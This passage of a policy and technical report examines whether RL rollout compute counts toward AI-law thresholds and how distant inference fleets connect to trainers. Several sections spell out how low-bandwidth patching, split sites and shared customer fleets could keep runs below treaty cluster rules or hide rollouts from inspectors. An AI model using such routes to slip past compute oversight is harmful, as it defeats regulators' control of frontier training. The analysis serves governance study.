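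Some modifications are so large that the definition doesn't matter. Cursor's own training made up 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. If the original model accounts for the other 15%, Cursor used more than five times the original's compute. Even if Cursor's share were all reinforcement learning with a retention rate of 0.1, updates alone would be about 20% of Composer 2.5's compute, still more than the original's 15%.

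The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, applied a one-third rule to a developer's own later versions. It used fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to decide when a version became a new model. The final guidelines dropped this test. They treat everything the original provider does after pretraining, even after release, as part of the same model, so the provider's rollouts keep adding to one total.

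### Changes to the EU rules in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the amendments to implementation problems such as missing technical standards. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, and several smaller changes. None of these listed changes affects the compute threshold or how providers calculate compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the Commission must adjust the 10^25 figure when technology makes that necessary.

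The guidelines also seem to be unchanged in substance, although sources date them differently. The Commission's page gives 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates them to 2026 but describes the same 10^23 criterion. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a University of Trento summary, places their formal adoption in November 2025 and describes the same two estimation methods and one-third test.

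### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly includes reinforcement learning in its compute threshold. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

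The natural reading is that rollouts count, because the law includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning of this kind requires generating rollouts. But the law doesn't mention generation and has no equivalent of the EU's annex, so a developer could argue that only the trainer trains the model and the fleet merely runs it. The law also doesn't address discarded rollouts, graders or margins of error.

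California's wording is broader than the EU's in that it also covers integer operations. Some inference fleets store weights as integers and do much of their arithmetic in integer form to save time and memory. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. The Commission tells providers to count all levels of floating-point precision equally, but its annex doesn't mention integers.

The law is also unclear about companies that start from another developer's model. The model's total includes the original training run, but the duties apply to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. A company that downloads weights may or may not have "used" the compute that produced them. If only its own compute counts, whether that includes rollouts could determine whether the law covers the company.

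Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

No state agency can easily settle what compute counts. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

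New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. In the version legislators passed in June 2025, a frontier model also had to cost more than $100 million in compute. The definition mentioned neither reinforcement learning nor generation. A cost test is more sensitive to rollouts than a count of operations, because rollouts take more chip time per operation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments modeled on California's law, which also leaves unclear whether generation counts.

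### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26-operation threshold first appeared in American policy in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Like the first version of New York's law, it didn't specify which operations counted as training.

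The order also required companies to report the location and total capacity of any large computing cluster. It defined such a cluster as machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Reaching that capacity would take about 100,000 chips at the H100-like speed in the worked example, where the rollout fleet has about 3,090. Because the rule applied to each data center separately, a developer that placed its trainer and its inference fleet in different buildings wouldn't have had to add their capacities together.

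### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. Under the draft, owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and a coalition of countries would monitor its use. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

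A remote rollout fleet could easily stay below the bandwidth limit, since sending the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-parameter model every ten minutes takes an average of about 0.2 gigabits per second. The last criterion would still apply. If ten H100s in one country generate rollouts for ten in another, they perform one workload together, and the combined 20 chips exceed the limit. The shared workload would be hard to prove, however. In discussing secret training spread over many small sites, MIRI accepts that the owner of a site could deny any connection to the others.

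MIRI responded in April 2026 by adding a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It was targeting networks of small sites that exchange gradients, and it estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites. The change may affect rollout fleets even more, because generation depends more on memory than on peak speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes of memory but about 15% of an H100's speed. The original rule would have allowed about 107 H20s in an unregistered cluster, and the new one allows 13.

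### Whether location or ownership matters

In the EU and California, running a rollout abroad or on someone else's chips doesn't exclude it from the total. The AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission's hardware formula counts chips regardless of location. The guidelines also include work done on a provider's behalf to develop its model. However, if a customer modifies a model through the original developer's online fine-tuning service, the Commission may consider who controls the weights when deciding which of them made the modification.

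California's definition of a frontier model likewise depends only on the amount of compute. The law combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates but has no rule about who owns the chips. Location and networking matter only in the two texts with hardware rules, the revoked order and the draft treaty. Those rules determine which clusters owners must report or register, not how much compute a model took.

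| Text | Wording | Do rollouts count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk test (10^25) | All compute that contributed to capabilities, including private synthetic data and discarded samples | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose test (10^23) | Compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" | Unclear, leaning no |
| EU guidelines, one-third test | The annex's definition for the type of model | Yes if the original has systemic risk, otherwise unclear |
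| California SB 53 (10^26) | Computing for the original run and for "reinforcement learning" | Unclear, leaning yes |
| New York RAISE Act (10^26), as first passed | Operations used to train the model | Unclear |
| Executive Order 14110 (10^26), revoked | Operations used to train the model | Unclear |
| MIRI's draft treaty, cluster rule | Chips "networked to perform workloads together" | Yes, the rule covers the fleet's chips |

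## Experiments on how loosely the two halves can be connected

The cluster rules in Executive Order 14110 and MIRI's draft treaty identify clusters partly by fast links between chips. A trainer and a distant inference fleet may not need a fast link, depending on how outdated the fleet's copy of the policy can get before learning suffers and how much data must be sent to update it.

### How stale the policy can be

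Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, recommend letting the trainer get at most eight updates ahead of the fleet. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using Piché and colleagues' method of sending out new weights while the fleet is still generating responses. The trainer had to wait whenever it reached the limit, and eight worked best of the limits they tried.

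They judged each setting by fitting a curve of test scores against chip time, which separates the score a run would eventually reach from how quickly it gets there. They also tried the more common approach, in which the fleet generates a large batch and the trainer makes several updates from it. The two approaches reached similar final scores, but the continuous one used less compute to reach them because its chips were idle less. The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, stayed stable for 7,400 updates and 100,000 GPU-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, and for 7,100 updates on Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout.

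In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using only rollouts below a chosen staleness, measured in updates. Over the first 400 updates, looser limits slowed learning, and a limit of eight slowed it most. This is compatible with the ScaleRL result because Li and colleagues compared progress per update, while Khatri and colleagues compared progress per GPU-hour. A looser limit can produce more progress per GPU-hour because the chips wait less.

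Training can be much faster when generation and training don't wait for each other. AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, limits how far generation can run ahead of training and uses the oldest queued rollouts first. According to *Relax* (2026), AReaL trains up to 2.77 times as fast.

*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested staleness with bandwidth capped at levels typical of long-distance connections. Four data-center chips trained Qwen3-8B, and a pool of cheaper consumer graphics cards generated the rollouts. Results stayed within roughly 5% of a synchronous run with staleness limits of three, four and six steps, but training became unstable with a limit of 11. The paper describes each step as containing two model updates, so a limit of six steps may correspond to as many as twelve updates in ScaleRL's terms.

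Making many updates from one round of generation, as DeepSeek did, can also reduce accuracy. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per round of generation rose from 4 to 16. Even at 16 updates, however, 80–95% of tokens passed a check of whether they still fitted the current policy, so most of the stale text was still usable.

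### Why staleness and learning rate go together

Staleness is the number of updates since a rollout was generated, but the harm comes from how far those updates have moved the policy. That distance also depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight synchronizations. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using plain GRPO with no corrections for staleness. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between synchronizations. For example, if the highest stable rate is 3 × 10^-6 when the fleet gets new weights every 8 updates, it should be about 1.5 × 10^-6 when they come every 16. A developer with a slow connection can therefore compensate by lowering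 the learning rate, but the model will learn more slowly.

The same experiments show that short tests can mislead. Runs outside the stable range improved for a while before their scores collapsed. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a run that looks stable after 400 updates could still fail at 800. ScaleRL's runs lasted thousands of updates, so they are better evidence of stability than most of the shorter comparisons.

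### Corrections that make stale rollouts usable

Most corrections build on a ratio GRPO already uses, which is a token's current probability divided by its recorded probability. Weighting tokens by this ratio is called importance sampling, and it makes training on old data closer to training on new data.

A few tokens with extreme ratios can dominate the update. ScaleRL caps the ratio, so no token can count for more than a fixed multiple of its normal weight. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes a stricter rule, under which the trainer ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in its mathematics experiments). Ordinary GRPO clipping drops a high-ratio token only if the answer scored above average, and a low-ratio token only if the answer scored below average.

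On a 30-billion-parameter model that used tools, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, while the new method, with this stricter masking rule, trained stably for about 1,000. GRPO with the same rule was also stable, so the rule seems to have prevented the collapse, not the switch to one rollout per problem. The experiment didn't vary staleness systematically, so it doesn't establish a new upper limit on staleness.

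Other work examines which tokens destabilize training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to below-average answers containing a token that the current policy has become much less likely to generate. The harmful updates come from the text after that token, which the current policy would rarely reach. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes a tighter limit for only the stalest tokens in each batch.

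The fleet and the trainer also run different software, so they can compute slightly different probabilities even from identical weights. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer on both sides. In their early experiments, this raised the estimated final score from 0.52 to 0.61, but it made little difference for the same model once they had added their other improvements.

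A developer can also discard stale rollouts, which wastes the compute used to generate them. Li and colleagues divide staleness into the part that builds up before a rollout is finished and the part that builds up while it waits for the trainer. A slow connection adds to the first part because the fleet starts with older weights. Their system, PACE, reduces the second by rejecting rollouts when too many are waiting. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, even though it discarded finished rollouts. Rejecting rollouts lowers the retention rate, which raises the run's rollout share under the earlier formula.

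### Algorithms that tolerate much longer delays

The limit of about eight updates applies to GRPO and similar methods. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and Guo, 2026) presents an algorithm designed to train on old data without correcting it to look new. The paper reports effective training with lags of more than 400 updates. The algorithm also beat GRPO with importance sampling on competition mathematics, and matched an open coding model while generating a third as many rollouts.

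Offline reinforcement learning, used for *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), has the loosest connection. The fleet generates one fixed set of rollouts, and the trainer learns from it without sending back new weights. The two sites need no continuing connection, and someone could carry the data between them on a disk. The drawback is that the policy can drift away from the data as it learns, and the training data never includes its new mistakes. Still, an inspector can't assume that every reinforcement-learning run needs regular traffic in both directions.

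### How extra chips can make up for a slow connection

A fleet that spends part of its time waiting for weights can catch up by generating faster. The ECHO-2 team gives a condition for keeping the trainer busy:

k × T ≥ B + k × g

Here k is the number of training steps between shipments of new weights, T is the time for one training step, B is the time for new weights to reach the fleet, and g is the fleet's time to generate one batch. The left side is the time between shipments. The right side is the time the fleet needs to receive the weights and generate all the batches for that interval.

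For example, suppose a training step takes 1,600 seconds and shipping the weights takes 1,400, close to the times measured in ECHO-2. If weights are shipped every two steps, the fleet must generate each batch in 900 seconds, so it needs about 1.8 times the capacity of a fleet that receives weights instantly. If they are shipped every five steps, the fleet has 1,320 seconds per batch and needs 1.2 times the capacity. These intervals correspond to staleness limits of three and six steps, both of which worked in the experiments.

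The condition is conservative because it assumes the fleet generates nothing useful while weights are in transit. Machines can also shorten the delay by passing new weights to one another, so the trainer doesn't have to send a separate copy to each. In a test with nine rollout machines, this cut the delay from 1,830 to 1,437 seconds. When the trainer and fleet are at different sites, sending one copy between them can be enough, because the fleet's machines can share it over their local network.

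The team estimates that renting cheap, distant chips made the 8-billion-parameter runs about a third cheaper than centralized ones at the same accuracy, even with every weight still sent in full.

### Why most weights look unchanged after an update

A trainer can send far less than the full weights because most of the fleet's copy doesn't change from one update to the next, even though about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes the unchanged weights to rounding.

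The trainer keeps a precise, 32-bit copy of each weight, which the Adam optimizer adjusts at each update. Adam divides the weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so the weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. The learning rate in these experiments was 3 × 10^-6.

The trainer then rounds the weights to BF16, a 16-bit format that both the fleet and the trainer's forward pass use. BF16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.01, a typical size for a weight, the available values are about 0.00995, 0.01001 and 0.01007. A weight at 0.01001 that moves up by 0.000003 still rounds to 0.01001. It would take about ten such moves in the same direction for the weight to round to the next value.

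The small changes add up in the 32-bit copy, and the fleet's version of a weight changes only when the precise value crosses a rounding boundary. If every weight near 0.01 moved by the full learning rate at each update, and the precise values were spread evenly between boundaries, about 5% of them would cross each time. The measured share is lower, around 1% of all weights. One reason is that gradients often change sign from batch to batch and partly cancel in Adam's average.

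Larger weights are even less likely to change, because BF16 values are further apart at larger sizes. Very small weights can change more easily, but there are few of them. In the five models Miahi and Belilovsky examined, about 95–98% of weights were large enough that a single typical update was unlikely to change their BF16 values.

### How small the patches are

Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSE, turns this into a sparse weight patch. The trainer compares its new 16-bit copy of the weights with the previous one and lists the positions and new values of the weights that changed. It compresses the list and sends it to the fleet, which overwrites those weights. Because the patch contains new values instead of differences to be added, rounding errors can't build up and the fleet ends with an exact copy, which a checksum confirms.

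They trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 400 updates each, with four random seeds, and measured the share of weights that each update left unchanged. This share averaged about 99% and was always above 98%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a patch of about 140 megabytes replaced a full copy of 14 gigabytes, a 100-fold reduction. Their more detailed compression tests found a typical reduction of 79-fold, which would make the patch about 180 megabytes. In live runs over the public internet, with a learning rate one-third as high, patches averaged 108 megabytes.

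Each update still left more than 98.5% of weights unchanged when the fleet generated new rollouts only every 32 updates, so that training used older rollouts. Sending patches less often also reduces the total data sent. After eight updates, fewer than 2% of weights differed from the starting copy, compared with about 1% after one. One patch covering eight updates is therefore roughly twice the size of a patch for a single update, and about a quarter of the size of eight separate patches.

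Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found the same pattern in much larger models. In four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of BF16 weights stayed the same at each synchronization. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with five kinds of reinforcement learning, including asynchronous training and tasks with tools, between 0.60% and 0.70% of weights changed in each case. A 500-update run with patches earned practically the same average reward as one with full copies.

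They also compared number formats on the 30-billion-parameter model, which is a direct test of the rounding explanation:

| Format | Weights that changed at a synchronization |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit, FP16 (finer rounding) | 2.43% |
| 16-bit, BF16 (coarser rounding) | 0.61% |
| 8-bit, FP8 | 0.07% |

The result fits the explanation, since the same training produces fewer visible changes as the rounding gets coarser. A fleet using 8-bit weights therefore needs an even smaller patch. Miahi and Belilovsky had only projected the 8-bit figure, at about 0.3%, and they caution that it depends on details such as the scaling factors that 8-bit formats use.

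A patch is larger than the share of changed weights suggests because it must also record the position of each change. In Hu and colleagues' simplest format, each changed BF16 weight takes six bytes, two for the value and four for the position. If 1% of weights change, the patch is about 33 times smaller than a full copy. Storing the gaps between positions and compressing the values reduces each change to about 3.2 bytes, which makes the patch about 60 times smaller than a full copy. If 0.62% of weights change, it is 100 times smaller.

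The trainer can't save the same amount by skipping whole sections of the model, because the changes are scattered. About 95% of the blocks of weights had at least one change.

### Transfer times over a slow connection

A connection of 10 megabytes (80 megabits) per second is slower than many home broadband downloads. Sending a model with a trillion one-byte weights over it would take about 28 hours. If 0.1% of the weights change, a somewhat larger share than in the 8-bit measurement, and each change takes five bytes, the patch is 5 gigabytes and takes about 8 minutes to send.

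| Model | Full copy | Time at 10 MB/s | Patch | Time at 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 16-bit | 14 GB | 23 minutes | 0.14 GB | 14 seconds |
| 671 billion weights, 16-bit | 1,342 GB | 37 hours | 31 GB, uncompressed | 52 minutes |
| 1 trillion weights, 16-bit, 0.6% changed | 2,000 GB | 56 hours | 19 GB | 32 minutes |
| 1 trillion weights, 8-bit, 0.1% changed | 1,000 GB | 28 hours | 5 GB | 8 minutes |

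The first two rows use sizes from PULSE and SparseRL-Sync, and the last two are estimates from the measured shares.

If the trainer makes an update every five minutes, a full copy of the 8-bit trillion-weight model would be about 333 updates old when it arrived and up to 667 updates old when the next one replaced it. That is far too old for ScaleRL and risky even for an algorithm that tolerates 400. A patch would be about two updates old when it arrived and three or four when the next one came, which leaves time to generate and deliver the rollouts within a limit of eight updates.

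The fleet still needs one full copy of the model to start from, because each patch applies only to the previous version. A developer could send it before training begins, deliver it on disks, or start from an open model that the fleet's operator can download. A machine that misses a patch must get it later or download a new full copy.

PULSE expresses the same advantage as a bandwidth requirement. If the 7-billion-parameter model needs new weights after every 50 seconds of work, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time takes about 20 gigabits per second with full copies and 0.2 with patches. Making the interval ten times as long cuts both figures by a factor of ten. A treaty limit on bandwidth would have to be very low to interfere with such a run.

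### How much data the rollouts add

At the earlier figure of eight bytes per token, most published experiments send little rollout data back to the trainer. ScaleRL's standard batch had 768 rollouts of at most 14,336 generated tokens each, which comes to at most 88 megabytes and takes up to 9 seconds to send at 10 megabytes per second.

The slow connection couldn't carry the rollouts from a large run. The worked example generates 4 trillion tokens in 30 days. At eight bytes per token, that is 32 terabytes, or an average of 12.3 megabytes per second. Storing each token in three bytes and its probability in two would reduce the flow to 7.7 megabytes per second. If the fleet instead kept the eight-byte format but scored the rollouts itself and sent only the quarter that the trainer uses, the flow would be 3.1 megabytes per second.

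Rollouts usually need less bandwidth than full copies of the weights, but sending the weights as patches can reverse this. With an update every ten minutes, the 100-billion-parameter model in the example would need about 4,300 patches of 1.9 gigabytes, or 3.2 megabytes per second on average, while full copies would need more than 300 megabytes per second. Rollouts could therefore need about four times as much bandwidth as the patches if the fleet returns everything, and about the same amount if it returns only what the trainer uses.

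Even the larger of these flows is about 0.1 gigabits per second, a tiny fraction of what a big data center's connection can carry. An observer also can't tell how much the fleet generated by measuring the data it returns. In the example, three-quarters of the tokens might never leave the fleet's site, but the compute used to generate them would still count under the European Commission's rule on discarded data.

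### Larger models and higher learning rates

The evidence on patches extends to larger models than the evidence on staleness. Hu and colleagues measured which weights changed in the 671-billion-parameter model, but they calculated its transfer time from a test on a 106-billion-parameter model. In that test, which used ordinary networking between 128 chips, patches cut synchronization time from 45.6 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

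The systematic comparisons of staleness limits mostly used models of about 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with checkable answers. ECHO-2 also successfully trained a 32-billion-parameter model over a long-distance network, but left models above 70 billion to future work. Z.ai used the single-rollout method for GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, so asynchronous training works at that size. But the published experiments don't show how much staleness that training tolerated, and frontier developers haven't released comparable tests.

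A higher learning rate would make patches larger, because more weights would cross a rounding boundary at each update, and the fleet would need them more often, because the policy would move further between synchronizations. If the share of changed weights rose in proportion to the learning rate, a tenfold increase in the rate would raise that share from 1% to 10% and cut the saving from about 60 times to about 6 times.

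Developers have little room to do this with current methods. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, learning rates above about 5 × 10^-6 made GRPO unstable, and the stable rates were also the ones that produced small patches. A future algorithm that could learn safely from bigger updates might need a faster connection. The rounding explanation also depends on how Adam limits the size of each update, and Miahi and Belilovsky warn that it may not hold for other optimizers such as Muon.

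LoRA is a common exception that makes the two halves even easier to connect. The developer freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. Nearly all of these added weights change at every update, so a patch saves nothing, but the whole set is small enough to send in full.

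## Training runs whose rollouts were generated at distant sites

Several companies have trained models with the trainer and the inference fleet far apart. The best-documented runs are INTELLECT-2, which used chips supplied by volunteers; Cursor's Composer 2, which used chips from a commercial inference provider; and a run by the company Pluralis, which used ordinary Macs.

### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2 as the first 32-billion-parameter model trained through globally distributed reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues at Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for decentralized training, spent two weeks training Alibaba's open reasoning model QwQ-32B on mathematics and programming problems. Prime Intellect controlled the trainer and the machines that checked incoming rollouts, while anyone with suitable hardware could join the inference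 fleet. The acknowledgements list 18 contributors, most by online handle only.

The trainer sent out full copies of the weights, splitting each into pieces that it passed to relay servers. Each volunteer's machine could start downloading pieces before the relays had the whole file. It then joined the pieces, computed a checksum (a short code that changes if any part of the file does) and compared it with the trainer's. If they differed, the machine discarded the copy and tried the next version. A full copy was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to reach every machine, at about 590 megabits per second.

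To generate rollouts, a volunteer's machine first queried a server to find out which training step still needed them. It picked its problems with a random seed computed from its address, the step number and the number of files it had already submitted. Volunteers therefore couldn't choose easy problems, and Prime Intellect could reproduce the selection later. The policy generated 16 answers to each problem, and the volunteer's machine ran any code they contained.

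The machine uploaded a file of results through a signed link, which triggered an event on a shared ledger. The event prompted Prime Intellect's checking machines to test the file, partly with TOPLOC, a method for verifying which model produced an output. The trainer read the files that passed. If a file failed, the system penalized the machine that sent it and removed that machine from the run.

In the main run, collecting enough checked rollouts for a batch took about 29 minutes after the weights arrived. Adding the 14-minute transfer gives 43 minutes, or about two of the trainer's 21-minute steps, so the trainer used rollouts from weights at least two steps old. Each step contained eight updates, so the rollouts were at least 16 updates stale, twice the limit that worked best for Khatri and colleagues. The low learning rate of 3 × 10^-7, a tenth of the rate in the main PULSE experiments,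 probably made this staleness easier to tolerate.

Jaghouar and colleagues give the ratio of inference to training operations as 4.5 in one place and about 4 in another, so rollouts took 80–82% of the reinforcement-learning compute. Under the earlier share formula, the trainer would have learned from 7–8% of the generated tokens, or less if the count includes the extra pass in which it recomputed probabilities. This share is low partly because the fleet kept generating until it had a full batch of groups with mixed scores. Outsiders can't check the ratio because the paper doesn't report how many rollouts this wasted or how the team counted operations.

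The model improved only a little. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about two points. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The run is good evidence that volunteers on ordinary connections can supply a trainer with rollouts, but weaker evidence that the method produces large gains.

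### Composer 2

Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, is a much larger commercial model, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor trained it starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe.

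Federico Cassano, who led the research, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor ran all the updates on one cluster and spread inference over smaller ones because very large single clusters are hard to find on the market. He remembers four clusters in total, while Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* quotes him as saying three and sometimes four. Fireworks also presents clusters in different regions to its customers as one pool of capacity, so a customer may never deal with the chips' owner.

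After each training step, the trainer uploaded a compressed patch to an S3 bucket (Amazon cloud storage) and signaled that a new version was ready. Each inference cluster downloaded the patch and rebuilt the weights itself, with no direct connection to the trainer. Someone monitoring the training site's network would see patches going to a cloud storage service, but not which inference clusters downloaded them.

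Reported patch sizes vary. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts them at a few gigabytes. Fireworks AI gives an example, not necessarily Composer 2, in which patches average 20.3 gibibytes and a full copy is 1,024 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte). Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* gives a typical patch size of 3–5% of the model, with a full copy every 25 steps. On that schedule, 50 steps of the example above would require two full copies and 48 patches, which matches the 94% saving Fireworks reports.

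Even the 20.3-gibibyte patches would need little bandwidth. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks says in the Sequoia Capital interview that a training step took 5 to 15 minutes. Sending one such patch every ten minutes would average about 0.3 gigabits per second for each cluster. He says that new weights usually arrived in under a minute and that the fleet then paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load them.

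Each rollout was a whole coding session, which could run to about 50 turns. The inference fleet generated the model's side of the session, while a separate Cursor system ran the code in a virtual machine. A rollout could thus depend on three sites, one to generate the model's text, one to run the code and one to update the weights. The fleet also switched to new weights mid-session, as in PipelineRL, so one rollout could contain text from several policy versions.

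Composer 2's rollouts also carried much more data per token than the eight bytes in the earlier estimate. Kimi K2.5 divides most of its weights into "experts" and picks eight of 384 for each token at each layer that has them. Small numerical differences can make the trainer pick different experts than the fleet did, which distorts the update, so the fleet sent back its choices for the trainer to reuse. With about 60 such layers and two bytes per choice, this adds almost a kilobyte per token before compression. A 200,000-token rollout would be about 190 megabytes instead of 1.6. In runs like this one, the returning rollouts could need far more bandwidth than the patches.

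### One fleet for customers and rollouts

Cursor generated rollouts on chips that also served its paying users. In a statement in Fireworks AI's *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale*, Cassano says that Cursor scales reinforcement learning up when customer traffic is low and down when it is high. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he gives the example of Composer 1.5, the previous model, which customers were still using while Composer 2 was being trained. When demand for Composer 1.5 was lowest, Cursor took some of its GPUs to speed up the training of Composer 2.

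A single visit to a data center is a poor way to measure training compute when chips switch between generating rollouts and serving customers. Suppose a pool of 3,000 chips serves customers, except that 2,000 of them generate rollouts for eight hours each night. An inspector would find no rollouts at noon and two-thirds of the chips generating them at midnight, while rollouts actually use 22% of the day's chip-hours.

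Cursor used the fleet for a third purpose, testing the model during training. Its software reserved a deployment, moved GPUs to it and loaded the weights to be evaluated. The European Commission does not count compute used for such evaluations, so an accurate total for Composer 2 would need a record of what each chip was doing and when.

The software interface doesn't reveal the purpose of the work. Fireworks AI offers rollouts through the same kind of interface that developers use to build chatbots. Prime Intellect also used this kind of interface for the model described in *INTELLECT-3* (2025). The inference fleet consists of standard servers, and a small program called the orchestrator collects their rollouts for the trainer and sends them new weights. A log from one of those servers could look like ordinary customer traffic, while the orchestrator's log would show both rollout generation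 and training.

### How Composer 2's compute divided

Cursor hasn't published the split between rollouts and updates, and the two companies give very different accounts of the usual split. Cassano calls it a myth that reinforcement learning needs far more operations for inference than for training. He attributes this impression to inefficient open-source inference software. Since training on a token takes about three times the work of a forward pass, he argues that a well-optimized system should need only a third as many GPUs for inference as for training.

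Fireworks AI, by contrast, advertises that reinforcement learning is "~80% inference", based on rollouts taking 70–80% of the elapsed time in synchronous systems. Rollouts could take that much of the time and still account for a small share of the operations. Fireworks also sells rollout capacity, so it has an interest in a high number.

Cassano's ratio of one-third corresponds to a rollout share of 25%, the share the formula gives when the trainer uses every token once. INTELLECT-2's figure of about 80% is also a share of operations, but its trainer learned from a much smaller fraction of the generated tokens. Better inference software reduces the number of chips a fleet needs, but not the operations spent on rollouts that the trainer discards. Neither figure can replace a developer's own count.

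### Composer 2.5 and the move to a larger site

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. It started from the same base model and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, but Cursor didn't state in the announcement where the rollouts ran. The only source for their location is a social media post, reposted on traeai, that places them on Fireworks alongside production inference. This is plausible because the earlier run worked the same way, but a repost is weak evidence.

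In the same announcement, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. This model was to use Colossus 2, a site with the equivalent of a million H100s. Cursor had said when it announced the partnership that a shortage of compute was holding back its training. A developer that generates rollouts at many sites because it can't rent one large site may have less reason to do so once it gains access to a large site.

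### Fourteen Macs and one data-center chip

Pluralis, another company working on decentralized training, generated all the rollouts for a July 2026 run on consumer computers. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes how 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated rollouts from a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and a single Nvidia B200 in a data center updated it. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, which he kept using while it generated rollouts.

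The Macs never connected to the trainer or to each other. Everything went through a Cloudflare storage bucket. The trainer uploaded a new numbered version of the weights about every ten minutes, after roughly four updates. The median patch was 82 megabytes, compared with 9 gigabytes for a full copy. A small pointer file identified the newest version, and every twentieth version included a full copy for machines that were joining or had fallen behind. One new machine was generating with current weights 124 seconds after it started.

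A typical Mac worked on eight questions at a time, with eight attempts at each, and uploaded each group of attempts as soon as it was finished. The trainer rejected any group more than three versions old. After 444 updates, the model's accuracy on biomedical questions it hadn't seen before rose from 29% to 63%. The improvement is much clearer than INTELLECT-2's, although it covers a single task and started from a low score.

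Miahi argues that Macs suit this work because most of the compute in post-training is inference, which is true of time but probably not of operations in his own run. About half the groups in each training batch were reused, so the trainer used each group about twice on average. Under the share formula, rollouts took about 14% of the operations if the trainer used nearly every group the Macs produced, and about 25% if half the groups expired unused. Macs made up 14 of the 15 machines, but one B200 can perform far more operations per second than all 14 Macs combined.

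### Other runs

In Templar Research's *grail-v0*, strangers were paid to generate rollouts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One data-center GPU running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts in each six-minute window, but the most productive participant submitted more than 7,000, probably by running many GPUs under one account. The trainer could track the rollouts without knowing how many machines had produced them or where those machines were.

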